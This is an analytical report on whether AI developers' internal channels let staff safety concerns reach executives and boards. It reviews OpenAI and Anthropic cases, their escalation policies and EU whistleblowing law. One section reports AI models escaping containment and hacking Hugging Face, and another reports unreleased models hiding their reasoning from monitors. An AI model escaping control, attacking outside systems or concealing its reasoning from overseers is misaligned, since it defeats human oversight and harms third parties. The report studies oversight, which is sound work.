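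Taylor and Summers later cited this finding as rejecting the idea that any AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. The published finding is narrower, because it is about the directors' motives. A director might vote to remove a chief executive because she no longer believes what he tells her about safety reviews. Her reason would be lost trust, and a lawyer could accurately write that no concern about a product's safety motivated her vote. So the finding is compatible with everything Toner has said.

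An auditor would want to know whether the board had received accurate information about the safety processes and whether GPT-4 Turbo skipped a review, but the summary contains no finding on either. The full report may well have one, since WilmerHale looked at the issues people had brought to the old board and at others it identified itself. Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024) quotes a joint statement in which Toner and McCauley repeated what they had told WilmerHale, that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". An auditor with access to OpenAI should first ask for the report and the interview notes on the Deployment Safety Board.

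### Aschenbrenner and Leike

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is the clearest public example of an employee below executive level taking a concern to OpenAI's board. He worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo the year before, arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to some board members. He said HR then gave him a warning for doing so.

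OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his account, the company cited a leak, because he had shared a planning document with outside researchers, but also told him that the memo was why he was fired instead of warned again. In July 2024, an OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that his raising concerns had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security.

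Neither side gave its version under oath, but the dispute should have left documents. Aschenbrenner described a warning, which would have a date and a reason, and personnel files should also show what happened to other employees who shared similar documents outside the company. If they kept their jobs, his account becomes much more likely. It would also be worth asking the directors who received the memo what they did with it, since neither account covers that.

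Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. In a post on 17 May he wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's priorities, and that safety had taken second place to products. Altman replied publicly that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. The leadership had plainly heard Leike's concern. He objected to what it then chose to do, which a better hotline would not have changed.

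OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and, in late 2024, Campbell's AGI Readiness team. Campbell testified that members could look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her continue the work. The escalation channels may be unchanged, but the first stage of escalation is weaker because fewer people have the job of noticing long-term risks.

### What OpenAI changed

Along with the WilmerHale summary, OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors, new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and additional board committees, including one on mission and strategy. Three new directors joined the board, and Altman returned to it. OpenAI did not say in the announcement who would read the hotline's reports.

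The bigger change for safety was the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI's board set up in May 2024 with Altman as a member. In September the board turned it into an independent oversight committee without Altman, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and with the power to delay a release. On paper this answers much of Toner's complaint, since the company must now brief the committee on safety evaluations and the chief executive is not a member. It may also address Campbell's testimony that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' safety experience. But the committee still depends on company staff for its information, which was the weakness Toner described.

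### Staff concerns in 2026

By 2026, staff at several developers were jointly voicing their concerns in public. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported in July on a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development. The signatories included senior executives.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". The New York Times described the reaction based on interviews with a dozen employees at several companies, in an article that The Irish Times republished. One Anthropic employee told a staff group chat that Coxon had only said publicly what they had all been saying. Six of the dozen said workers were now urging top executives to pause development. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced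 the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively hold their companies to their safety commitments.

In an interview, Coxon described a "gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped. He did not point to a specific warning that managers had suppressed, so it would be wrong to count his resignation as a failed escalation.

The executives had clearly heard the general concern. On the Sunday before Coxon's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Altman told a staff meeting that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. The Times also listed pressures against slowing down: both companies planned to sell shares to the public, they feared that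 an agreement to pause might break antitrust law, and Chinese competitors were close behind.

Collective pressure protects individuals and is harder to ignore than one email, but it also turns specific concerns into a general one. An engineer who reports that a test used the wrong checkpoint gives her company something to check and fix. When hundreds of people say that development is too fast, a chief executive can agree with them without delaying next week's launch.

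Two months later, on 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that the models were hard to contain in internal tests and sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought that researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profits first.

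An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work. Both replies describe what the companies do about the risk, but not how staff concerns reach executives. Executives could be "out of touch" because managers soften the concerns they pass up, as happened before the Challenger launch, or because the executives have read the same test results as staff and drawn a different conclusion.

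### Before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A prior staff warning about the test setup would be AI's closest parallel to the Challenger teleconference, but the Times article does not mention one. Nine of its sources described staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gathering after the disclosure to discuss what to do.

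The best lead is the report by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman about two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives about poor monitoring of models during testing. Whether the emails count as a warning about this incident depends on when the employees sent them and which tests they meant. Someone with access to the company's email could check both in an afternoon. Hindsight could make one complaint among many look like a clear warning, as with the foam strike on the space shuttle Columbia.

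### Lost or outweighed

The table sorts the concerns by how far they got.

| Concern | How far it got | Best public evidence | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT launch, 2022 | Not to the board | Toner's interview | Not told, perhaps because nobody thought it mattered |
| Accuracy of safety information, to 2023 | The board, possibly in false form | Toner's interview, general sworn testimony | Disputed |
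| GPT-4 Turbo review, 2023 | Independent directors | Sutskever's memo, from second-hand knowledge | Arrived, but apparently unchecked |
| Aschenbrenner's security memo, 2023 | Some board members | His interview | Arrived; retaliation disputed |
| Leike's priorities dispute, to 2024 | Top leadership | His post and Altman's reply | Arrived and outweighed |
| Calls for a pause, September 2026 | Chief executives | Unnamed staff, executives' public statements | Arrived, accepted in principle |
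| Doubts about unreleased models, November 2026 | Unknown | Unnamed sources | Cannot tell |

Most of these concerns reached decision-makers, whereas at General Motors warnings went from committee to committee for years. The difference may partly reflect whose accounts become public. Sutskever sat on the board, Leike ran a team, and Toner and McCauley were themselves decision-makers. They had direct access to senior leadership, and journalists wanted to talk to them. A junior engineer whose report sat unread in a mailbox is less likely to know that, and less likely to find an interested reporter. The public record therefore probably overstates how often concerns reach decision-makers.

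Delivering a concern is also only part of being heard. None of these accounts describes a written answer explaining the decision to the person who raised the concern. Altman's reply to Leike comes closest, but he posted it after Leike had left.

### The Whistleblower Initiative's cases

AIWI, which helps insiders find legal and other support, found more than 70 whistleblowing cases at AI and technology companies and has published 22. Six involve named insiders and 16 involve unnamed ones. AIWI reports that most of the named insiders raised their concerns internally first, and usually went outside the company after that failed. Its case list supports this for four of the six: Lukasz Krupski at Tesla, Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru at Google, and Shane Jones at Microsoft. It classes the other two, Frances Haugen at Facebook and Daniel Kokotajlo, as external. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher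 whose case AIWI groups with the Right to Warn letter. In its post announcing the collection, however, AIWI claims that all six used internal channels first.

Four out of six is a majority, but six cases is a small sample to generalise from, and the four come from Tesla, Google and Microsoft between 2018 and 2024. The summaries of the 16 unnamed cases mostly don't mention whether anyone told a manager before talking to a journalist. One exception concerns xAI, Musk's AI company, where former employees said that safety staff had repeatedly warned management that the company's tools could enable child sexual abuse material. The collection is also broader than its headline suggests, since one entry is about slow progress on data-centre deals, which is hardly a safety concern. It lists seven OpenAI cases and six xAI cases, but the accompanying text counts six and five.

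One of the 16 resembles the engineer's case in the first section of this report. In April 2025 eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut the time for safety evaluations from months to days, and that it ran some tests on earlier versions of the models it released. OpenAI told the newspaper that the versions were almost identical. Outside readers cannot judge whether that answer was sound, but an auditor inside the company could compare the two versions' test scores and look for any record that a member of staff raised the question before release.

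Even a perfect count of insiders who tried internal channels first would not show how well those channels work. Suppose staff at each of two companies raise 100 concerns internally, and the first company resolves 90 while the second resolves none. If four frustrated people from each company then go to the press, and two more from each go there directly, both companies would have four internal-first cases out of six.

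### Weighing the witnesses

Testimony is strongest when it can be checked or when it hurts the witness's own case. Sutskever's admission that he had not verified his allegations weakened his own memo. His testimony about the memo's existence, length and recipients can be checked against the document, but his beliefs about Altman's honesty are harder to check.

Nearly everyone in the case had an interest. Sutskever still held a financial stake in OpenAI, thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers, and had founded a rival company. Toner was defending a decision that led to her losing her board seat. Musk, who brought the suit, owns a competitor. His expert on nonprofit governance charged $1,500 an hour and offered opinions on facts he had been asked to assume. Sutskever's interests also conflicted with each other. His stake gave him a reason to protect OpenAI, which makes his criticism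 of its chief executive somewhat more credible.

A trial is also a poor substitute for an inquiry because the court decides a different question. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Lawyers had little reason to trace a safety review step by step unless doing so helped show that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission.

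Readers also cannot tell how independent unnamed sources are. The Times's dozen employees may share group chats, and Mills's two dozen may include some of the same people. If ten people learn of an alarming test result from the same chat, they can all describe it in good faith, but their accounts still rest on one observation. Unlike a newspaper reader, an auditor can ask each of them how they know.

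Like the disaster inquiries, insider accounts leave out the concerns that companies resolved quietly. A lack of public accounts is also hard to interpret. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, listed no public whistleblowing, retaliation or leaks at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. It also recorded nothing new at OpenAI since that summer, although the Initiative lists subpoenas from OpenAI to its nonprofit critics and a public objection by a senior employee in that period.

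## What published escalation policies say

Insider accounts cover only the few concerns that became public, but a written policy should cover them all, because it states what the company promises to do with any concern staff report. Among the developers of the most capable models, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published such a policy. A useful way to read both is to follow a single concern through them, such as that of an engineer who suspects her company tested an earlier checkpoint than the one it will release in six days.

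### The engineer at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, the Compliance team runs the Integrity Line, the anonymous hotline that OpenAI opened in April 2024.

OpenAI prefers that staff raise safety concerns during ordinary work, in research discussions and launch reviews, because judging them takes a lot of context. Staff may go to Compliance at any time, but the company mainly wants them to do so when discussion has not settled the matter. The engineer would therefore probably start with the evaluation team. No one has to keep a written record at this point, although the six days have already started.

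OpenAI also asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues reached it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. That is fair advice for someone who took part in the discussion, but the engineer didn't, and she can't tell whether anyone discussed the checkpoint.

If she does go to Compliance, what happens next depends on whether her report counts as misconduct or as an "AI Safety Concern". OpenAI's examples of safety concerns include gaps in launch processes and noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which fits her case. But its examples of misconduct include intentional violations of its policies on safe testing. So her report is about misconduct if somebody used the old checkpoint on purpose, and about safety if it was a mistake. She has only a log, so finding out would take an investigation, which OpenAI promises only for misconduct.

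OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within 2 business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews the people involved and decides whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator then agrees on the outcome with HR and the appropriate manager. The reporter gets an update within 30 days of the report, barring extenuating circumstances. For some types of concern, such as harassment, OpenAI may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether they need support or have suffered retaliation.

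At OpenAI, Compliance reviews reports of safety concerns with "relevant subject matter experts" to establish whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. If not, the reviewers may take the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises management on safeguards) or the board's Safety and Security Committee, "as appropriate". OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation, and it sets no deadline for an acknowledgement, a decision or a reply. OpenAI also forbids retaliation for raising safety concerns, but its list of concerns that may get a later check for retaliation does not mention safety.

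The conflict-of-interest check also appears only in the misconduct procedure. The people who know most about evaluation checkpoints probably work on evaluations, so Compliance could consult an expert from the team whose test the engineer is questioning.

Neither procedure suits a launch in six days. If Compliance treats the report as misconduct, the engineer should get an acknowledgement well before the release, but the update could come 24 days after the release. If Compliance treats it as a safety concern, she could get an answer within the hour or months later, and either would be consistent with what OpenAI has promised.

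The safety review has two strengths for getting a concern heard. It checks whether the right people have the right information, which is more relevant to her case than whether somebody broke a rule, and it brings in technical knowledge. It is weak on timing and on giving reasons. OpenAI promises to tell an anonymous reporter when the review has ended and to communicate outcomes "to the extent appropriate", but it doesn't promise to explain the decision.

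There is a case for keeping safety concerns out of the misconduct procedure. A formal investigation is meant to find someone who did something wrong, and an honest disagreement about a test may not involve any wrongdoing. Investigating it would put the head of evaluations on the defensive and make the engineer an accuser. OpenAI also warns that some people will be dissatisfied with the result because people disagree in good faith. These are good reasons not to call the review an investigation, but they don't justify having no deadline, since a team that can acknowledge a harassment complaint in two business days can do the same for a complaint about a launch.

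The October 2024 version of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* set no deadlines. It also referred concerns about launches to the teams responsible for the subject, which for the engineer could have meant the evaluation team again. The 2026 version is better on both points, but its examples of reportable misconduct are narrower. The 2024 examples included any violation of company policy on safe testing, deliberate or not, while the 2026 examples include only intentional ones. If the evaluation team broke the Preparedness Framework by mistake, the engineer had a stronger claim to an investigation under the older policy.

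### The engineer at Anthropic

In December 2025, Anthropic first published a policy on one kind of report, those about possible breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) dates a revised version to February 2026 in one place and to 24 March in another, so an auditor should ask for the full version history. The main commitments also appear in section 4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

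Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, updated on 23 July 2026, lists three ways for staff to raise safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible RSP violations. Anthropic promises to investigate reports of possible noncompliance with the RSP, document them and tell the board. It makes no such promise about forum posts, though they may well get a quicker and better answer.

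Whether the engineer's concern qualifies depends on whether the company has broken a commitment, and the February 2026 rewrite changed those commitments. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels regardless of what competitors did. Since February, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. It describes the goals in its published safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". An employee who thinks the company has fallen short of an industry recommendation may be right but have no noncompliance to report. The rewrite also added duties, such as publishing a Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months. But the reporting channel now covers fewer disputes about whether a model is safe enough, a change that required no edit to the reporting policy.

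The engineer might still qualify. Anthropic commits to documenting the evaluations of each model that a Risk Report covers, so presenting an old checkpoint's scores as the new model's would arguably be a breach. But Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release. It promises a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If her model is a smaller upgrade, there may be no document before launch that would contain the wrong scores.

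If the report qualifies, she can choose who receives it. In December 2025, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, and reports about the officer's conduct went to Anthropic's president. Under version 3.4, the options must include the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic's changelog lists no change to this clause since the February rewrite, so it probably dates from then or earlier.

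Adding a board member is an improvement on paper, but the wording does not require an independent one, so an executive who is also a director would qualify. It is also unclear when the rule applies. The officer approves deployment decisions, interprets the RSP, and receives reports that someone has breached it. The engineer's complaint is about the evaluation team. But if the officer has already approved the launch based on the test scores, the complaint is partly about that approval, and Anthropic does not say whether the approval counts as the officer's conduct. The chief executive approves Risk Reports jointly with the officer, and no equivalent rule covers complaints about him.

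Anthropic promises to investigate reports of potential noncompliance promptly, take corrective action on those it substantiates, and document what it finds. Every quarter it updates the board on these reports, whether or not it has substantiated them. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board promptly and may tell the public.

The quarterly update on unsubstantiated reports is the best feature of either company's policy. It shows directors the objections that managers looked at and dismissed, information that Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore lacked before the Challenger launch. But a quarterly update comes too late for the engineer, who has six days. The board gets prompt notice only after somebody has decided that she is right. If her report is still under investigation on the day of the launch, Anthropic has not promised to tell the board that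 it exists.

A change in July 2026 also affects who can notice a problem. Anthropic used to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who hold regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and gives the rest a minimally redacted version. Its reasons, the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth, are sensible. But Anthropic relies on readers of the unredacted reports to raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much, and there may now be fewer of them.

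The table compares the three procedures.

| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: RSP breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Breaches of law or company policy | Good-faith concern about harm from OpenAI's AI | Possible breaches of one policy |
| Who receives it | Manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, hotline and others | Compliance, directly or by hotline, if normal discussion is not enough | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive |
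| Acknowledgement | 2 business days (target) | No date | No date |
| News for the reporter | Within 30 days | When the review ends | No date |
| Investigation | Yes | No, a review | Yes, "promptly" |
| When the board hears | Possibly, if serious | "As appropriate" | Quarterly; promptly if substantiated and material |

OpenAI accepts more kinds of safety concern, while Anthropic promises more for the one kind its published policy covers. OpenAI's policy covers concerns about risks that break no rule. At Anthropic, such a concern would go to the forum or fall under some internal policy that the public can't read.

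### Developers that publish less

AIWI's *AI Companies*, the page for its Publish Your Policies campaign, rates companies on three levels by how much of their reporting system outsiders can see. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than the existence of a policy, a general ban on retaliation and a contact address. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including who and what it covers, how investigations work and how long they take. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, retaliation complaints and reporters' satisfaction.

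AIWI launched the campaign in July 2025, and more than 35 signatories joined it. At the time, OpenAI was the only developer at Level 1. Anthropic published its policy that December, and AIWI called it partial because it covers neither breaches of law nor other misconduct. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had still published nothing or only fragments. The campaign page's comparison table still lists Anthropic's policy as unpublished, so the December article is more reliable on this point. No company on the list has reached Level 2, although AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of some 70 Dutch companies published statistics on their cases.

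These levels measure openness only. A company could reach Level 1 with a terrible policy, as AIWI points out. The Future of Life Institute tries to score quality as well, and its two latest editions give these averages out of 10:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Basis of the July 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | Published policy on RSP breaches |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 | Answers to the Institute's survey |
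| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | Published policy of January 2026 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | Harassment policy and survey answers |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | Survey answers from 2025 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 | Group code of ethics |
| Mistral | not scored | 0.5 | Short public statement |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | Nothing found |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | Nothing found |

Google's public code of conduct tells staff where to raise concerns and forbids retaliation, but the full policy is not public. Meta's code refers to a whistleblower policy that outsiders can't retrieve. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a protocol for AI risks, under which all reports would go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. xAI says its employees have protections for telling government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Mistral says it has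 a formal policy and an anonymous channel.

Of the three Chinese developers, Alibaba has a group code of ethics that tells employees to report violations to a compliance officer and protects them from retaliation. Z.ai answered the Institute's survey but skipped the whistleblowing questions, and the Institute found nothing from DeepSeek. Because the Institute gives 0 wherever it has no information, a score of 0.0 reflects what a company has disclosed, and DeepSeek may have an excellent reporting channel or none.

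### How far to trust the scores

The Future of Life Institute rates each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items in five groups: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigation, governance of the system, and provisions specific to AI safety. It took most items from ISO 37002 (the international standard for whistleblowing systems), International Chamber of Commerce guidelines and the EU's whistleblowing directive. The overall score is the average of the five group averages, so the four items on AI safety count as much as the eight on reporting channels. A panel of outside experts then reviews these scores and other evidence and gives each company a letter grade for governance. Each expert chooses how to weigh the evidence. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C and Google a C-.

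The Future of Life Institute's earlier scores are out of date for Anthropic and OpenAI. The previous edition came out on 2 December 2025 (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*), before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own. In that edition, the institute gave Anthropic 0 for making its policy accessible, and it now gives 10. The newer edition covers evidence only up to 3 June 2026, a month before version 3.4 of the RSP. For xAI, which did not answer the latest survey, it uses the previous year's answers.

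Some item scores do not match the documents they are based on. OpenAI gets 10 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 10 for giving feedback within three months. Those scores are fair for misconduct, but the deadlines do not apply to safety concerns. OpenAI gets 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although it states that staff can exchange messages anonymously through the Integrity Line. It gets 10 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, which its policy does not contain, while Anthropic gets 0 although its rules include a board member among the recipients. Scoring those items from the documents, and counting only deadlines that apply to safety, would lower OpenAI's average from 5.4 to 4.6 and raise Anthropic's from 5.7 to 5.9.

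Google scores 10 on all four AI safety items, but its published average for the group is 9. An average of 10 would raise its overall score to 5.8 and put it first in the published ranking, so differences of a few tenths between companies mean very little.

Meta's score rose from 2.2 to 4.7, but much of the gain may be credit for a plan. Its score in the AI safety group went from 0 to 7.5 in one edition, which accounts for 1.5 of the 2.5 points gained. The only AI-specific procedure the Institute describes at Meta is a protocol the company was still developing.

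Companies can also report more protection in surveys than their policies give. The Institute asked companies whether they protect staff who go to outsiders, such as regulators or journalists, after internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the fullest option, "broadly protected", and added a note about government agencies. Its policy protects reports to agencies, but it lists media leaks of confidential information as misconduct and mentions possible protection for going to the press only in an appendix on the EU. The scorers gave OpenAI 5 out of 10 on this item, which suggests that they noticed the difference between its answer and its policy.

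An auditor can use the 29 items as a checklist but should ignore the ranking. The results on governance of the system (performance measures, record-keeping, training and outside certification) do hold across the industry. Every company scored 0 on every item in this group, except Meta, which got 10 for training.

### Documentary signs of a paper-only channel

Four features of a written policy should make an auditor suspect that the channel exists only on paper.

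The easiest weakness to spot is discretionary wording. An auditor can cross out every sentence that the company could not be caught breaking, which removes most uses of "may", "aim to" and "as appropriate". In OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns, this removes the whole route to senior leadership and the board. It leaves only the commitments that Compliance will review the report with experts and will tell an anonymous reporter when it has finished. In Anthropic's procedure, the investigation, the written record, the quarterly update and the notice of substantiated material risks all remain, although "promptly" leaves the timing open. Some discretion is unavoidable, because sending every concern to the board would bury the important ones. Discretion becomes a problem when it covers whether anyone with authority will hear about a concern at all.

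The lack of a deadline for safety concerns is more significant when the same company sets deadlines for something else, as OpenAI does with its two-business-day deadline for misconduct. A deadline is also of little use if it is longer than the time left before the decision, so the auditor should compare it with the usual gap between final testing and launch. If that gap is a week, a 30-day limit does not ensure that a concern reaches anyone in time.

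A third sign is that the person who receives a report is also responsible for the decision it concerns. To check for this, the auditor needs an organisation chart as well as the policy, so that she can compare who would receive each kind of concern with who made the decision in question. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both approves deployments and receives concerns about them, though staff can choose another executive. OpenAI's 2024 policy had the same weakness for launches. Meta's planned protocol may have it too, if the Chief AI Officer, who would receive every report, also approves releases.

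The last sign is that the reporter has no way to reach the board herself. OpenAI's published policy names a board committee that may hear of a safety concern, but Compliance and its experts decide whether it does. Anthropic's includes a director among the recipients only when the report is about the Responsible Scaling Officer. Leopold Aschenbrenner sent his security memo directly to OpenAI board members and says that HR gave him a warning for it. A sentence stating that staff may write to directors about safety would have settled in advance whether he was allowed to.

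None of these signs proves that a channel fails. A conscientious Compliance team might handle the engineer's report in an afternoon even if the policy promises her almost nothing.

### From promises to records

A policy is evidence of a procedure's design effectiveness. It can show that the procedure is bound to fail, for instance because complaints go only to the person they are about, but it can't show that the procedure works. AIWI lists the usual ways practice departs from a good policy: informal retaliation, investigators without enough resources, staff who don't know the channel exists, and managers who ignore the procedure. A procedure can also fail when people follow it, as NASA's managers did at every level of the launch approval for Challenger.

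A policy is still useful for planning the rest of an audit, because each firm promise in it should have left a record. If Anthropic's quarterly updates began with the February 2026 rewrite, the board's papers should contain at least two updates by the end of September, even if they record only that nobody reported anything. The company also promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed the RSP's main procedures, and an auditor can ask whether the reviewer looked at noncompliance reports. AIWI noted that the first version of the reporting policy committed Anthropic to monitoring compliance with the policy without specifying what the company would measure.

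At OpenAI, Compliance is responsible for tracking each concern. The auditor should ask for the list of safety concerns since January 2026, with the report date, the experts consulted, the decision date and the related launch for each. The concerns that Compliance did not pass on matter most. If the list leaves them out, nobody at OpenAI can check how Compliance has applied the phrase "as appropriate".

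## Legal duties in the EU and California

Two laws set minimum requirements for how AI developers handle staff concerns. The EU's whistleblowing directive applies to employers in every industry, while California's SB 53 applies only to developers of the largest AI models. An auditor can test a company's reporting channel against the specific duties in both. But a company could meet all of these duties and still launch a model six days after an engineer reports that the company may have tested the wrong checkpoint, without having replied to the engineer.

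### Who the EU Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) binds governments, which had until 17 December 2021 to pass national laws that meet its minimum standards. A developer with offices in three EU countries is therefore subject to three national laws.

Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, every private employer with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel and a procedure for following up on reports. The threshold applies to each legal entity, so an American developer's subsidiary with 60 staff in one EU country needs a channel even if its parent company has one at home. Entities with 50 to 249 workers may share the staff who receive and investigate reports. The Directive gives larger entities no such permission, which suggests that they need their own arrangements, but its recitals, which explain the reasons for it, describe procedures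 that take reports from workers across a corporate group. If a 400-person subsidiary relies on a hotline at headquarters, the auditor should ask for the national legal advice behind that choice.

Besides employees, the Directive protects freelancers, shareholders, board members, trainees, the staff of contractors and suppliers, former workers, and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. It also protects colleagues and relatives of the person reporting who could suffer at work because of the report. An outside evaluator who spends three weeks inside a developer, as METR's did at Anthropic, would also be protected if EU law governed the relationship. However, companies only have to open their internal reporting channels to their own workers. An evaluator who is denied access can still report to a public authority.

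To qualify for protection, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe, when she reports, that the information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. An honest mistake does not remove the protection, and her motives don't matter.

### What the channel must do

The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give the reporter feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. The Directive defines feedback as information on what the company has done or plans to do, and why. That is more than either OpenAI or Anthropic promises in its published policy. The feedback can still contain little information, because the recitals allow a company that has not yet decided what to do to say so.

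Under these deadlines, if someone raises a concern six days before a launch, the acknowledgement could lawfully arrive the day after the release, and the feedback three months after that.

The Directive requires an impartial person or department to follow up on a report. Under its recitals, whoever does this should be independent and have no conflict of interest, though in a small company it may be someone with another role, such as the head of compliance or a board member. If the Directive applied to a report at Anthropic that questioned a launch the Responsible Scaling Officer had approved, the company would have to assign the follow-up to someone else, even if the reporter had chosen to tell that officer.

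Only authorised staff may learn the reporter's identity, or any information that could directly or indirectly reveal it, unless she explicitly consents. If only four people open the test log, forwarding its file name to the evaluation team could breach this rule even with her name removed. But nobody can examine the checkpoint without asking that team about it, so an auditor should look for evidence that the investigator noticed this problem and asked for her consent before contacting the team.

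Companies must also keep a record of every report, but for no longer than necessary. If an EU entity cannot produce these records, either it has received no reports or it is breaking the law.

### Retaliation and going public

Besides dismissal, the Directive's list of retaliation includes a poor performance assessment, a withheld promotion, a transfer of duties, and blacklisting across an industry. In court, the reporter has to show only that she made a report and then suffered a detriment. The court must presume that the report caused the detriment unless the employer proves it had duly justified grounds.

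Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about whether he was fired over his security memo, and their dispute shows what this rule changes. If the Directive had covered him and the subject of his memo, he would have had to prove only that he sent the memo and was dismissed, and OpenAI would have had to produce evidence for its reason. An auditor can apply the same presumption to each person who reported a concern and later received a warning, a low rating or a dismissal. The auditor can then check what reason the employer could prove from its file.

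Staff may report to a public authority without reporting internally first, though governments must encourage internal reporting where the company can deal with the breach and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation. People who go to the press or post online are usually protected only if they have already told a public authority, with or without telling the company first, and seen no appropriate action within the time limits. They are also protected if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public, that an authority would probably not act, or that reporting to one would expose them to retaliation.

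Of these routes, only the danger exception is quick enough for the engineer. It is also the route her evidence supports least, because she has only one identifier, which somebody may have reused.

### What each country decides

The Directive lets each country decide whether companies must accept and follow up on anonymous reports, so a developer could lawfully ignore an anonymous report in one EU country but not in another. A person who reports anonymously and is later identified is protected against retaliation in every EU country, but her report may never be investigated.

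Countries can also extend protection to subjects outside the Directive, require channels at companies with fewer than 50 workers, and set their own penalties for retaliation or for revealing a reporter's name. An auditor who checks a multinational's single EU policy only against the Directive may therefore miss stricter national duties. She needs to ask which country's law governs each group of staff, and whether that law requires the company to handle anonymous reports. The Directive required the European Commission to report by December 2023 on how countries had implemented it, and by December 2025 on the effect of their laws. Those reports are a sensible place to look for gaps, but the auditor still needs to read the national laws.

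### Breaches of the AI Act

The Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety and data protection. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies the Directive to reports of breaches of that Act, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*. This extension took effect on 2 August 2026. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) reported that, before then, the Commission held that protection would not apply automatically, though some reports already qualified under areas such as product safety or privacy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued instead that the AI Act is itself a product safety law and so fell under the Directive from the start. The argument still matters to anyone who faced retaliation for reporting a breach before August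 2026.

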